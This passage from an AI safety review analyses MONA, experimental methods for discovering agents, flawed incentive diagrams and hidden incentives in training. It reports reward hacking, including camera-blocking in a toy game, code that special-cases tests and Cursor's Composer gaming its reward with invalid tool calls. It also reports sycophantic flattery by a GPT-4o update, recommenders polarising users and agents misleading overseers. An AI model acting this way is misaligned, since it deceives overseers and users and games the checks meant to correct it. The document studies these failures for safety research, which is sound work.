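The main language-model experiments used the second method. The prediction market is a harder case for the theorem, because a forecast can reward a hack without any arrow from later states to the approval. The team proves that if the approval perfectly forecasts the best possible policy's future reward, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the ordinary objective. They present this as a sign that MONA need not reduce performance. But if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy includes the hacks. In Camera Dropbox, approval based on a perfect forecast of the flawed reward would favor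 blocking the camera, since two boxes earn more than one.

Theorem 3.1 still holds in that case. The forecast depends only on the present step, so the agent has no control incentive on later states, yet it learns the same hack as an ordinary agent. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer not forecasting a high value for actions that set up a hack, which the theorem doesn't assume.

The informal argument for MONA is older than the theorem. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed agents that act on an overseer's approval, and a system with no stake in later rewards clearly has no reason to prepare for them. The proof only checks which paths exist, so it adds little to that reasoning, but it does make the assumptions explicit. It requires that no arrow run from later events to the overseer's approval, and it shows that the agent may still have an incentive to manipulate that approval. A designer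 who drew the fixed copy's decision in the diagram could have spotted the problem with outcome-based approval before training anything.

### Learned approval and later tests

Real overseers won't have the accurate approval used in Camera Dropbox. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried replacing it with learned approval. It first confirmed the original difference between the ordinary agent and the MONA agent using the team's released data, without repeating the full neural-network training. In that data, the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

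Heath then trained two classifiers on examples from the game. One predicted the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the chance that it would lead to the hack. Heath used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The lack of hacking is weak evidence for learned approval, because an agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath makes this point and adds that most configurations had only one run, and that his runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might have improved the agents' performance or brought the hack back. His second classifier also learned from examples of the hack, so this overseer had information about the behaviour that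 MONA is supposed to prevent even if no one recognises it.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) does not test MONA by name, but it compares similar training objectives for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Training on final outcomes produced behaviour closest to planning over the whole task, while training on one-step rewards produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. A third objective rewarded every step but kept the same best policies as outcome training, and the resulting behaviour stayed close to full planning. Feedback at every step therefore doesn't make a system short-sighted if training still adds up the rewards. The ordinary models in the MONA experiments also received feedback on every step and still hacked.

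Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists MONA among several ways to limit what a system optimises for. Others include choosing an action that is merely good enough, or choosing at random among the better ones. According to the plan, most of these methods had not been tested in frontier systems, with MONA the notable exception. The plan cites the same experiments as evidence and calls for more work on how much such methods reduce performance. The core MONA team moved on to other projects after publishing.

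### Objections and replies

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, some models wrote code that used a long list of special cases to recognise each test and return the expected answer, although the penalty for long code made this a poor strategy. The team replies that hacks within one step are usually easier to detect and prevent, and that designers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one accurately. Each step must also be too small for the system to do unacceptable damage within it. The team accepts that this could severely restrict a system much more capable than people.

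The theorem also allows that the agent may have an incentive to mislead the overseer. Asking the agent to explain its actions first could make this worse, by giving it a chance to argue for bad ones. One sceptic asked whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. A member of the team replied that the theorem permits the overseer to see the immediate result of each action. If the overseer approved a click on the wrong link, it would see the wrong page and approve going back, so the agent could be inefficient but still useful. Another of the researchers argued that it is easier to fool a person about the result of several weeks' work than about a single step. Both replies are plausible for agents of roughly human ability, but weak for an agent that can mislead its overseer at every step.

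A more immediate concern is that MONA can reduce performance, because the agent gives up strategies that its overseer can't foresee, including good ones such as AlphaGo's 37th move. The team proves that if approval accurately forecasts how an expert would do from each state onward, the MONA agent will collect at least as much reward as the expert. It can therefore improve on imitation, but ordinary training will usually collect more reward. MONA did better on the true measures in these experiments partly because the team had chosen tasks with flawed rewards. On tasks where the reward is sound, an agent that collected less of it would do the task less well. In 2025 the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead, except where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

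Readers also pointed out that MONA resembles how chatbots are usually trained on human feedback, with people rating one response at a time. The team agrees, and considers such training safer than rewarding a system for the final outcome of a long task. MONA extends it to tasks with many steps, and can combine approval with rewards from the environment over a limited horizon. The similarity makes MONA less novel but more relevant to developers who are moving from rating single responses to training agents on long tasks.

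Training can also produce a system that pursues long-term goals no reward encouraged. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a system trained myopically might still learn to plan for the long term. The MONA team accepts the point and says that its method removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning.

Other critics accept that MONA works but doubt that it addresses the most pressing problem. One alignment researcher argued that if long-horizon training caused visible problems, developers would shorten the horizon without being persuaded by research on toy tasks. He did not expect the first systems that greatly speed up safety research to have long-term hacks that nobody could see. He would rather put the effort into using weaker models where possible and into safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned.

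A member of the MONA team replied with the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Errors appear later, and the developers attribute them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. They never identify the hack, but they could still measure a drop in bugs if they switched to MONA. He added that a company that waited until it needed MONA would probably do badly at first, since nobody has much practice producing good approval for realistic tasks. The critic found this scenario plausible, and more likely once such failures start to appear in deployed products. They agreed that nobody yet knew how much MONA would reduce performance on realistic tasks.

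## How can experiments identify the agents in a system?

In every diagram so far, the analyst chose which nodes to label as decisions and which as utilities, and that choice can change the conclusion. For example, one diagram of Q-learning permits a control incentive on the next state, and another rules it out. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed settling such questions by experiment. An experimenter changes how the world responds to a system's actions and checks whether the system's behaviour changes too. The pattern of changes shows which variables are decisions and which are their utilities.

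### Agents adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider.

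The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as an agent when it is useful to understand its behaviour as pursuing an aim. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues formalised this idea differently, by asking whether an objective allows a shorter description of the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test uses only the system's actual behaviour, so the rock might pass it. It also works badly for a system that chooses between two actions, because the description is already about as short as it can be.

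### The mouse on the ice

To represent changes in how the world works, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable in the diagram. It represents how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable of a decision is the agent's decision rule. The resulting diagram, called a mechanised causal graph, can also have arrows between mechanism variables. Causal modellers usually assume there are no such arrows. For example, the way altitude affects air temperature doesn't depend on how many mountains a country has. An agent's decision rule is different because it depends on what the agent's actions will achieve.

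Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), which affects its new position (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. The mechanism variable of X is p, that of U is q, and that of D is the mouse's rule for choosing. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

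p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right succeeds with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, so the mouse should go right. If the cheese is usually on the left instead (q = 0.1), going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%.

| Chance of landing where it chose (p) | Chance that cheese is on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
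| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Any value | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Any value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the mouse switches from right to left when q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, its decision rule depends on where the cheese is, and it counts as an agent. The change in q has to be large enough, because an experimenter who only reduced q from 0.9 to 0.8 would see the mouse keep going right and could wrongly conclude that it wasn't adapting.

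The mouse can adapt only if it can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice many times, so that it learns from earlier trials. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes p or q in every trial, waits until the mouse has finished learning, and then records how it behaves. Moving the cheese in a single later trial, without the mouse's knowledge, is an intervention on the ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it.

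Repeated trials also explain where an arrow between mechanisms comes from. In another of their examples, a simple learning program repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a payout. The machine's payout rule affects the payout in one round, which affects how the program chooses in the next. If the analyst leaves the individual rounds out of the diagram, a direct arrow remains from the payout rule to the program's decision rule.

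### From experiments to a labelled diagram

The procedure starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms, but no arrows or labels. To find the arrows, the experimenter takes two variables at a time, varies one, and holds everything else fixed. If the second variable changes, there is an arrow from the first to the second. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery. In the mouse example, it finds arrows from the iciness of the floor and the location of the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

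These arrows don't yet show what the mouse wants. It responds to the iciness only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To separate ends from means, the experimenter breaks the link between a variable and its effects, and checks whether the decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. Setting q to 0.5 makes the mouse equally likely to find cheese on either side, so changes in the iciness no longer affect its choice. This shows that position was only a means. The cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is no link to break, and the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese's location.

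A second check tests whether the response has a purpose. The experimenter breaks the link between the decision and its effects, for instance by setting p to 0.5 so that the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese. By contrast, a program that automatically copies another program will change whenever the original does, even if nothing depends on the copy's output, so the copy's response is not a decision.

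An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is a terminal edge. Each terminal edge identifies a utility, whose mechanism it starts from, and a decision, whose mechanism it points to. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. All other variables are chance variables. For the mouse, this gives the diagram an analyst would have drawn by hand, with D as the decision, U as the utility and X in between. Kenton and colleagues also used the procedure to find mistakes in earlier diagrams of an actor-critic system, in which one component advises another, and of a recommender trained on a model of its users.

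The procedure could need a great many experiments. Kenton estimated, in a reply below his forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but the published procedure also tries every setting of the remaining variables for each pair. If each variable has two possible values, each additional variable doubles the number of settings. Kenton suggested merging variables when the procedure would take too long.

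### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 of *Discovering Agents* states that the procedure recovers the true diagram, with the right arrows, decisions, utilities and grouping into agents, if five assumptions hold:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to the same agent, and no such path connects different agents.
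2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts the best decision rule available given what the others do, including for situations that it rarely meets.
3. If two rules are equally good, the agent always chooses between them in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal edges point to.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, for example by copying them, reversing them or ignoring them.

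In the proof, the experimenter tests whether a variable is a decision with a given utility by making each variable on the path between them copy the one before, so that the utility equals the decision. The agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow. If the decision has no effects, all rules are equally good, and the agent has no reason to switch.

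Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about connected agents the most restrictive and the others more benign. In their examples, they calculated what ideal players would do, but for neural networks several of the other assumptions are also demanding. Training doesn't reliably find the best policy. In the MONA team's auction task, for example, the agents never settled on collusion, although it would have earned them the most. The theorem also requires a network to behave optimally in situations that it rarely meets in training and so gets little practice in.

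The assumption about ties is a problem because two training runs with different random starting points can produce different networks that score equally well. An experimenter who compared single runs could mistake the difference between these networks for adaptation, so each condition would need many runs. The freedom to change any mechanism is realistic in a simulator, where a programmer can rewrite the rules and train again, but not for a recommender's users, because nobody can choose how people's opinions respond to what they read.

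Detecting an agent requires less than drawing the whole diagram correctly. The procedure will identify a decision if the model includes the decision's goal, or a step towards it, and that goal or step matters enough to shape the system's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the best policy, and the system must be able to respond to it. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also mislabel some other variables as decisions.

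### Frozen policies and training processes

A network's weights usually stay fixed once training ends. Suppose a network controls the mouse and has learned always to go right. If the cheese moves to the left, the network will still go right, but one retrained in the new conditions would go left. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

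They treat thermostats in the same way. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on in cold weather. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

A retraining experiment can therefore show why training produced a particular policy. In the recommender example, polarising posts earned more clicks only because they changed users' opinions. If engineers retrained the recommender on simulated users whose opinions never changed, and it switched to neutral posts, they would know that training had fitted the original policy to its effect on opinions. They wouldn't know whether the deployed recommender would look for another way to polarise users if the usual posts stopped working, or just keep showing the same posts. Even if the deployed policy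 is frozen and doesn't qualify as an agent, it would still be unsafe, because it would polarise users wherever conditions resembled those in training.

Language models complicate the distinction because they can adapt to what they read without any change to their weights. Suppose a model playing the mouse's game reads that the controls are now reversed and starts choosing left. Its policy has changed if "policy" means the rule it follows for the rest of the game, but not if it means the fixed function from all the text it receives to its next action. Either definition is reasonable, and under the first, the deployed model is an agent even though its weights are frozen.

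Later work generally treats such adaptation as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat with a species that evolves thicker fur. They place language models at the top of Dennett's scale of adaptation because people can teach them things in a prompt, and they suggest changing mechanisms on different timescales to measure how fast a system adapts. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' idea. They rate a thermostat as not adapting and a language model as adapting through its context.

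A claim that a deployed model is or isn't an agent should specify whether the model's weights can change when the effects of its actions change, or only its context. To test for adaptation in context, an experimenter would keep the weights fixed, change what the model's actions do, let the model observe the change, and check whether its later actions still produce the same result. If they don't, the model may not have been aiming for that result, or it may have failed to detect the change or work out how to respond.

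Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, drew a related distinction in the discussion below Kenton's post. He suggested that evolution would have given humans different spinal reflexes in another environment, so a reflex is a product of adaptation by evolution, much as a thermostat is a product of adaptation by its designers. He contrasted this inherited agency with the agency of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts half-developed.

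The assumption that decision rules change only between trials can be too simple even for humans. In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov pointed out that people can change their decision rules in response to a single event, and that others can anticipate this. An accurate diagram would then need arrows from ordinary variables to decision rules within a single interaction.

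### Agents that the method misses

Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which the procedure draws the wrong diagram because the agents are not connected in the way the theorem requires. One is the assistance game, the set-up behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and the robot that is learning the human's preferences receive the same utility. The experiments find the right arrows between mechanisms, but the last step groups decisions by the utilities they share, so it treats the human and the robot as one agent. It would also treat several AI systems trained on a common score as one agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that differences in what each decision-maker remembers might help separate the agents, but leave this to future work.

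In the other example, an agent's decision doesn't directly affect its own utility. Suppose a landlord cares only about whether a flat is clean, and a tenant wants to avoid both cleaning and fines. The tenant has to decide whether to clean without knowing whether the landlord will inspect. The inspection comes too late to affect how clean the flat is, so no causal path runs from the landlord's decision to the landlord's utility. But a landlord who is known to inspect often will get a cleaner flat, because the tenant's decision rule depends on the landlord's.

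In such a case, the procedure labels the landlord's decision and utility as chance variables. The theorem's ideal players take each other's decision rules as given, so the landlord never considers inspecting more often to influence the tenant. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents would learn to use their own decision rules to influence others. This matters for AI systems whose supervisors examine or simulate their policies, because such a system could benefit from how its policy looks to supervisors as well as from its actions.

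### The choice of variables

The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has variables for a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
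| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each of these is a reasonable description of the same events. In general, if the model leaves out a utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities, and if the model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions.

This can be a serious error in an incentive analysis. Suppose an analyst models the recommender that polarises users to get more clicks, but leaves clicks out of the model. If neutral posts were the ones that polarised users, the recommender would show neutral posts instead, so its decision rule responds to how posts affect opinions. With clicks missing, opinion has no further effects in the model, and the procedure labels it as a utility. Polarisation would then seem to be the recommender's goal rather than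 a means to clicks, and the analyst might expect it to keep polarising users even if that no longer produced clicks.

Kenton and colleagues advise including variables for anything an agent could use to exert influence and anything that might be valuable in itself. The analyst needs a definite way to measure and set both the mechanisms and the ordinary variables, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), the later journal version, says in its abstract that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

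In a comment on Kenton's post, Ryan Carey objected that the analyst must also decide which variables are mechanisms. In a physical system, it may be unclear what counts as a policy, or which of the policy's causes represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey asked, for example, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that there was still no full procedure for identifying agents.

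Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but replied that repeated trials provide a natural one, as in the slot-machine example. This works well for training, which consists of distinct episodes, but less well for a model that runs continuously after deployment. Leventov argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it or observe it separately from the variable it governs. In response to doubts about practicality, Everitt said that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment isn't possible, "at least not yet". He thought the main value was in knowing which experiment would settle the matter in principle.

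*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the point about variables to agency in general. It argues that whether a system is an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary, which causal variables the observer uses, and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adaptation. For example, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of keeping it at 20°C. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system.

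The disagreement has a limited effect on safety arguments because, once the experimenter has specified a change and a way to retrain the system, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the system an agent. But the graphical criteria require labelled decisions and utilities, so anyone who uses them still has to defend the choice of variables.

### Later uses and groups of agents

Researchers have since used the same ideas for other purposes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses arrows between mechanisms to model someone who predicts an agent's choice from its decision rule. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intentions by how it would adapt its behaviour to changes in the environment. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes-or-no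 answer, and instead propose a measure of how goal-directed a system is.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) investigates when a group of agents acts as a single agent. Anything can count as an agent that maximises a constant utility, because every policy is then equally good. To exclude such cases, the paper calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

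They then compare a detailed model of the group's members with a simpler model that treats the group as one agent. The simpler model is valid if it predicts the same results as the detailed one under every corresponding intervention. By this standard, they prove that an actor-critic system can count as a single agent that maximises reward, even though neither of its two components does.

They also tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same.

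| Voting system | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduced prediction error by 95% under the payment system and by 89% under median voting, but slightly increased it when a random citizen decided. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. They had to specify in advance which citizens belonged to which country, so the experiment tests a proposed grouping and doesn't search for new ones.

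## What happens when the diagram is wrong?

The graphical criteria are theorems about diagrams, so they apply to a real system only if its diagram has the right arrows. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the risk with two diagrams of the same situation. In the correct diagram, a decision affects a variable X, and X affects the utility. The other diagram omits the arrow from X and shows the decision affecting the utility directly. Both diagrams fit the same probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the agent. Only the correct one permits a control incentive on X. The recommender whose click rate could be written as either 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D or 0.5 + 0.2·D was such a case.

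Another pair of diagrams in the appendix differs only in the direction of one arrow. In an invented example, a stop signal and a warning light always match, and an AI system observes only the light. If the signal turns on the light, an optimal system may respond to the signal, but if the light triggers the signal, setting the signal by hand changes nothing the system observes. Records of normal operation would look the same in both cases, so a designer who drew the arrow backwards could wrongly believe that the stop signal reaches the system.

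### A score fitted to influenced users

A redesigned recommender in the same paper turned out to have this problem. Its reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than the number of real clicks. Posts still change the user's opinions, but the diagram has no arrow from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on opinion. Everitt and colleagues concluded that a recommender trained this way would treat changes to users' opinions as irrelevant to its performance.

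Kenton, Everitt and colleagues asked where the click model comes from. Companies commonly fit such models to data from past users, whose opinions had already changed in response to recommended posts. In the running example, users who saw polarising posts became polarised and clicked with probability 0.7, while those who saw neutral posts stayed moderate and clicked with probability 0.5. A model fitted to this data predicts the same probabilities, so the recommender again has an incentive to show polarising posts.

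| What the score measures | Neutral posts | Polarising posts | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 0.5 | 0.7 | Polarising |
| Clicks predicted from influenced users | 0.5 | 0.7 | Polarising |
| Clicks the user would make with their original, moderate opinions | 0.5 | 0.4 | Neutral |

Suppose that posts stopped changing opinions and the company collected new data. Users would stay moderate, the refitted click model would predict 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.4 for polarising ones, and a retrained recommender would switch to neutral posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. This dependence arises because users' reactions determine what the click model predicts. The original diagram can't show this link because its arrows describe the recommender in use and leave out how the company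 built the score.

The theorem is still correct. Once the click model is fixed, nothing the recommender does to a user's opinions can change its score, so it has no control incentive on those opinions. The recommender still polarises users, because the score includes the extra clicks that polarisation produced in earlier users. If the company keeps refitting the model to the recommender's own users, today's posts also affect later scores through users' opinions and click records.

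Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They wrote that the model must predict what the original user would click, and suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Farquhar and colleagues later described the design as a frozen model of the user's preferences, which corresponds to the last row of the table. But the same diagram fits both the safe and the unsafe design, so a reader who checked only the arrows could approve the unsafe one.

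### The condition on mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues write that this example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and its applications, including the work on path-specific objectives and overrides. They conclude that such analysis can be trusted only when no arrows run into the mechanism of any non-decision variable. Agents may adapt their decision rules, but the way every other variable depends on its causes must stay the same when the rest of the system changes. The fitted click model breaks this condition because the way it scores posts depends on how users react to them.

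The condition is close to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, causal modellers' usual assumption that mechanisms don't affect one another. Kenton and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, but point out that it fails when the process that generates the data includes agents, which they say is likely for social data and data from reinforcement learning.

This is a serious restriction for AI safety. Unlike a physical law, a learned reward model depends on the people who supplied its ratings. Taken strictly, the condition therefore excludes any system whose score comes from such a model, including most chatbots trained on human feedback. Kenton and colleagues suggest that diagrams with mechanism variables might support a more general analysis that allows these links, but they leave this to future work. Until then, an analyst can still use the retraining experiment,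 as long as they also rebuild every component that depends on people's reactions.

Kenton and colleagues also redrew the diagram that Langlois and Everitt had used for human overrides. The original had an arrow from the override to the agent's policy, which could be read to mean that the agent sees the override before it acts. In the new version, the agent sees only the state when it acts. Its decision rule can still depend on how overrides usually work, because the agent can learn this during training.

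### The actor and the critic

Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a private communication in 2019, which Kenton and colleagues describe. It concerns actor-critic systems, which have two learned components. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor follows the critic's advice by choosing the action with the highest estimate. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. The critic's own score is

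−(R − Y)²

where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic therefore does best when its estimates are accurate.

An actor-critic system as a whole clearly tries to influence the state and the reward, but a diagram that seems reasonable can fail to show this. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. The critic's estimates then affect its score only through Y. Neither the state nor the reward lies on this path, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on both.

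For example, suppose that one action brings a reward of 0 and another brings 1. An accurate critic reports these values, and the actor chooses the second action. If the environment changes so that the rewards are swapped, the critic learns the new values and the actor switches to the first action. The critic gains only from accuracy and the actor only from following advice, but together they pursue reward because the actor's decision rule depends on the critic's. The diagram leaves out this dependence.

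Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure finds two agents here, a critic and an actor. The critic chooses its estimates, and its utility is the accuracy score. The actor chooses the action, and its utility is Y. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the state but holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor behaves as before, because it adapts only once the critic does.

The corrected diagram removes the false assurance but doesn't show which incentives the system has, because the control criterion covers only single-agent diagrams. Kenton and colleagues write that analysts would need a new concept for influence that two agents exert jointly. A simpler option is to leave out the critic's estimates and draw only the action, state and reward. The resulting diagram has a single agent and correctly permits a control incentive on both the state and the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues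 later proved that an actor-critic system can count as one agent that maximises reward, which supports this choice.

### Long-term influence from short-sighted learners

A diagram can describe a learner's objective correctly but omit an outside process that modifies the learner. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* using population-based training, the method from their simulated recommender. In this method, copies of the best-scoring learners regularly replace the worst. Each learner's own training is the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop.

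One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, while cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. In this test, cooperating represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to influence the future. A learner that trains only on its immediate reward should always defect, and a diagram of its objective would contain no path from its action through the next state to its utility.

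Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected, but with population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the best scorers were copied frequently. The inner loop still gave no weight to future rewards. But an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects, so copying the best scorers tends to spread cooperation.

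A prediction task gave a similar result. Learners had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for both was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners under population-based training often accepted a worse immediate score to make the later task easier.

Krueger and colleagues suggested two explanations and tested each separately. To test whether a longer time horizon was enough, they replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximised total reward over a fixed number of steps. Agents cooperated only when that number was greater than one. The other explanation was that the algorithm mistakes a correlation for an effect. They tested this with Q-learning, using no outer loop and giving no weight to future rewards. The learner usually repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous step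 too, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward. With a specially chosen starting point, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect. The result still shows that a learner can fail the test without an outer loop.

In the simulated recommender, population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller shifts when it was below.

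Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to move learners between environments, which they call context swapping. It worked better in the dilemma than in the recommender simulation. In the dilemma, it reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although small populations with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues say it failed in the simulation because each learner eventually returns to the same environment, so the incentive is weaker but still there. The copies of the environment also become less alike over time.

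Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it. Short-sighted training hides the incentive to influence the future but leaves it in the environment. A developer who later adds an outer loop can therefore expose the incentive without changing the reward.

### Links to check in language-model training

Language-model developers also select, retrain and reuse models in ways that a diagram of the training objective would leave out.

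| Link to check | What it could reward |
|---|---|
| Choosing which checkpoint (saved version of a model) to release | Effects that the training objective ignores but the selection test measures |
| Retraining the reward model on later outcomes | Early actions that set up those outcomes |
| Training on users' reactions | Changing users so that they give better ratings |
| Reusing a model's outputs as training data | Rewarded habits in situations where the reward never applied |

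Checkpoint selection can follow the training objective closely or depart from it. *PragReST* (2026), on teaching models to understand implied meaning, selects the checkpoint with the highest training reward on new questions, which adds no new goal. *Paritok-4B* (2026), on shortening the text that coding agents have to read, compares five late checkpoints and selects the one from step 2,000 for release, partly because only that one passed all four tests on real workloads. It acknowledges that a reader who relied on the published measurements would choose step 2,200.

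The choice of which checkpoint to keep can affect safety. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. The misbehaviour typically appeared late in training, and choosing an earlier checkpoint avoided it completely in five of seven cases. Someone who selected only for task performance might well keep a later, misaligned version. But choosing once among five checkpoints is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best learners in a large population. None of these papers reports that a model learned through selection to influence later steps.

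In April 2025, user feedback influenced both the training of a GPT-4o update and the decision to launch it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the reward that had kept such behaviour in check. The episode shows that the same bias in user feedback can affect both the reward and the decision to launch. It isn't evidence of long-term manipulation, because flattery can earn approval in a single reply.

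Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a faster loop at the coding company Cursor in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of its Composer model, turns users' responses into rewards, and trains the next version, all in as little as five hours. One version increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Each version can also change how people work, which then affects the rewards for later versions. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user judges the whole result. Such feedback would give early actions credit for later outcomes, as in the MONA team's experiment with outcome-based approval.

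Cursor's engineers also found a path they hadn't intended. They had discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Discarded examples could never receive a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

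Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than simulated tests do, because users are trying to get work done and will notice failures. This is plausible for broken code but less convincing for gradual changes in what users want or expect, because users may be satisfied with the result.

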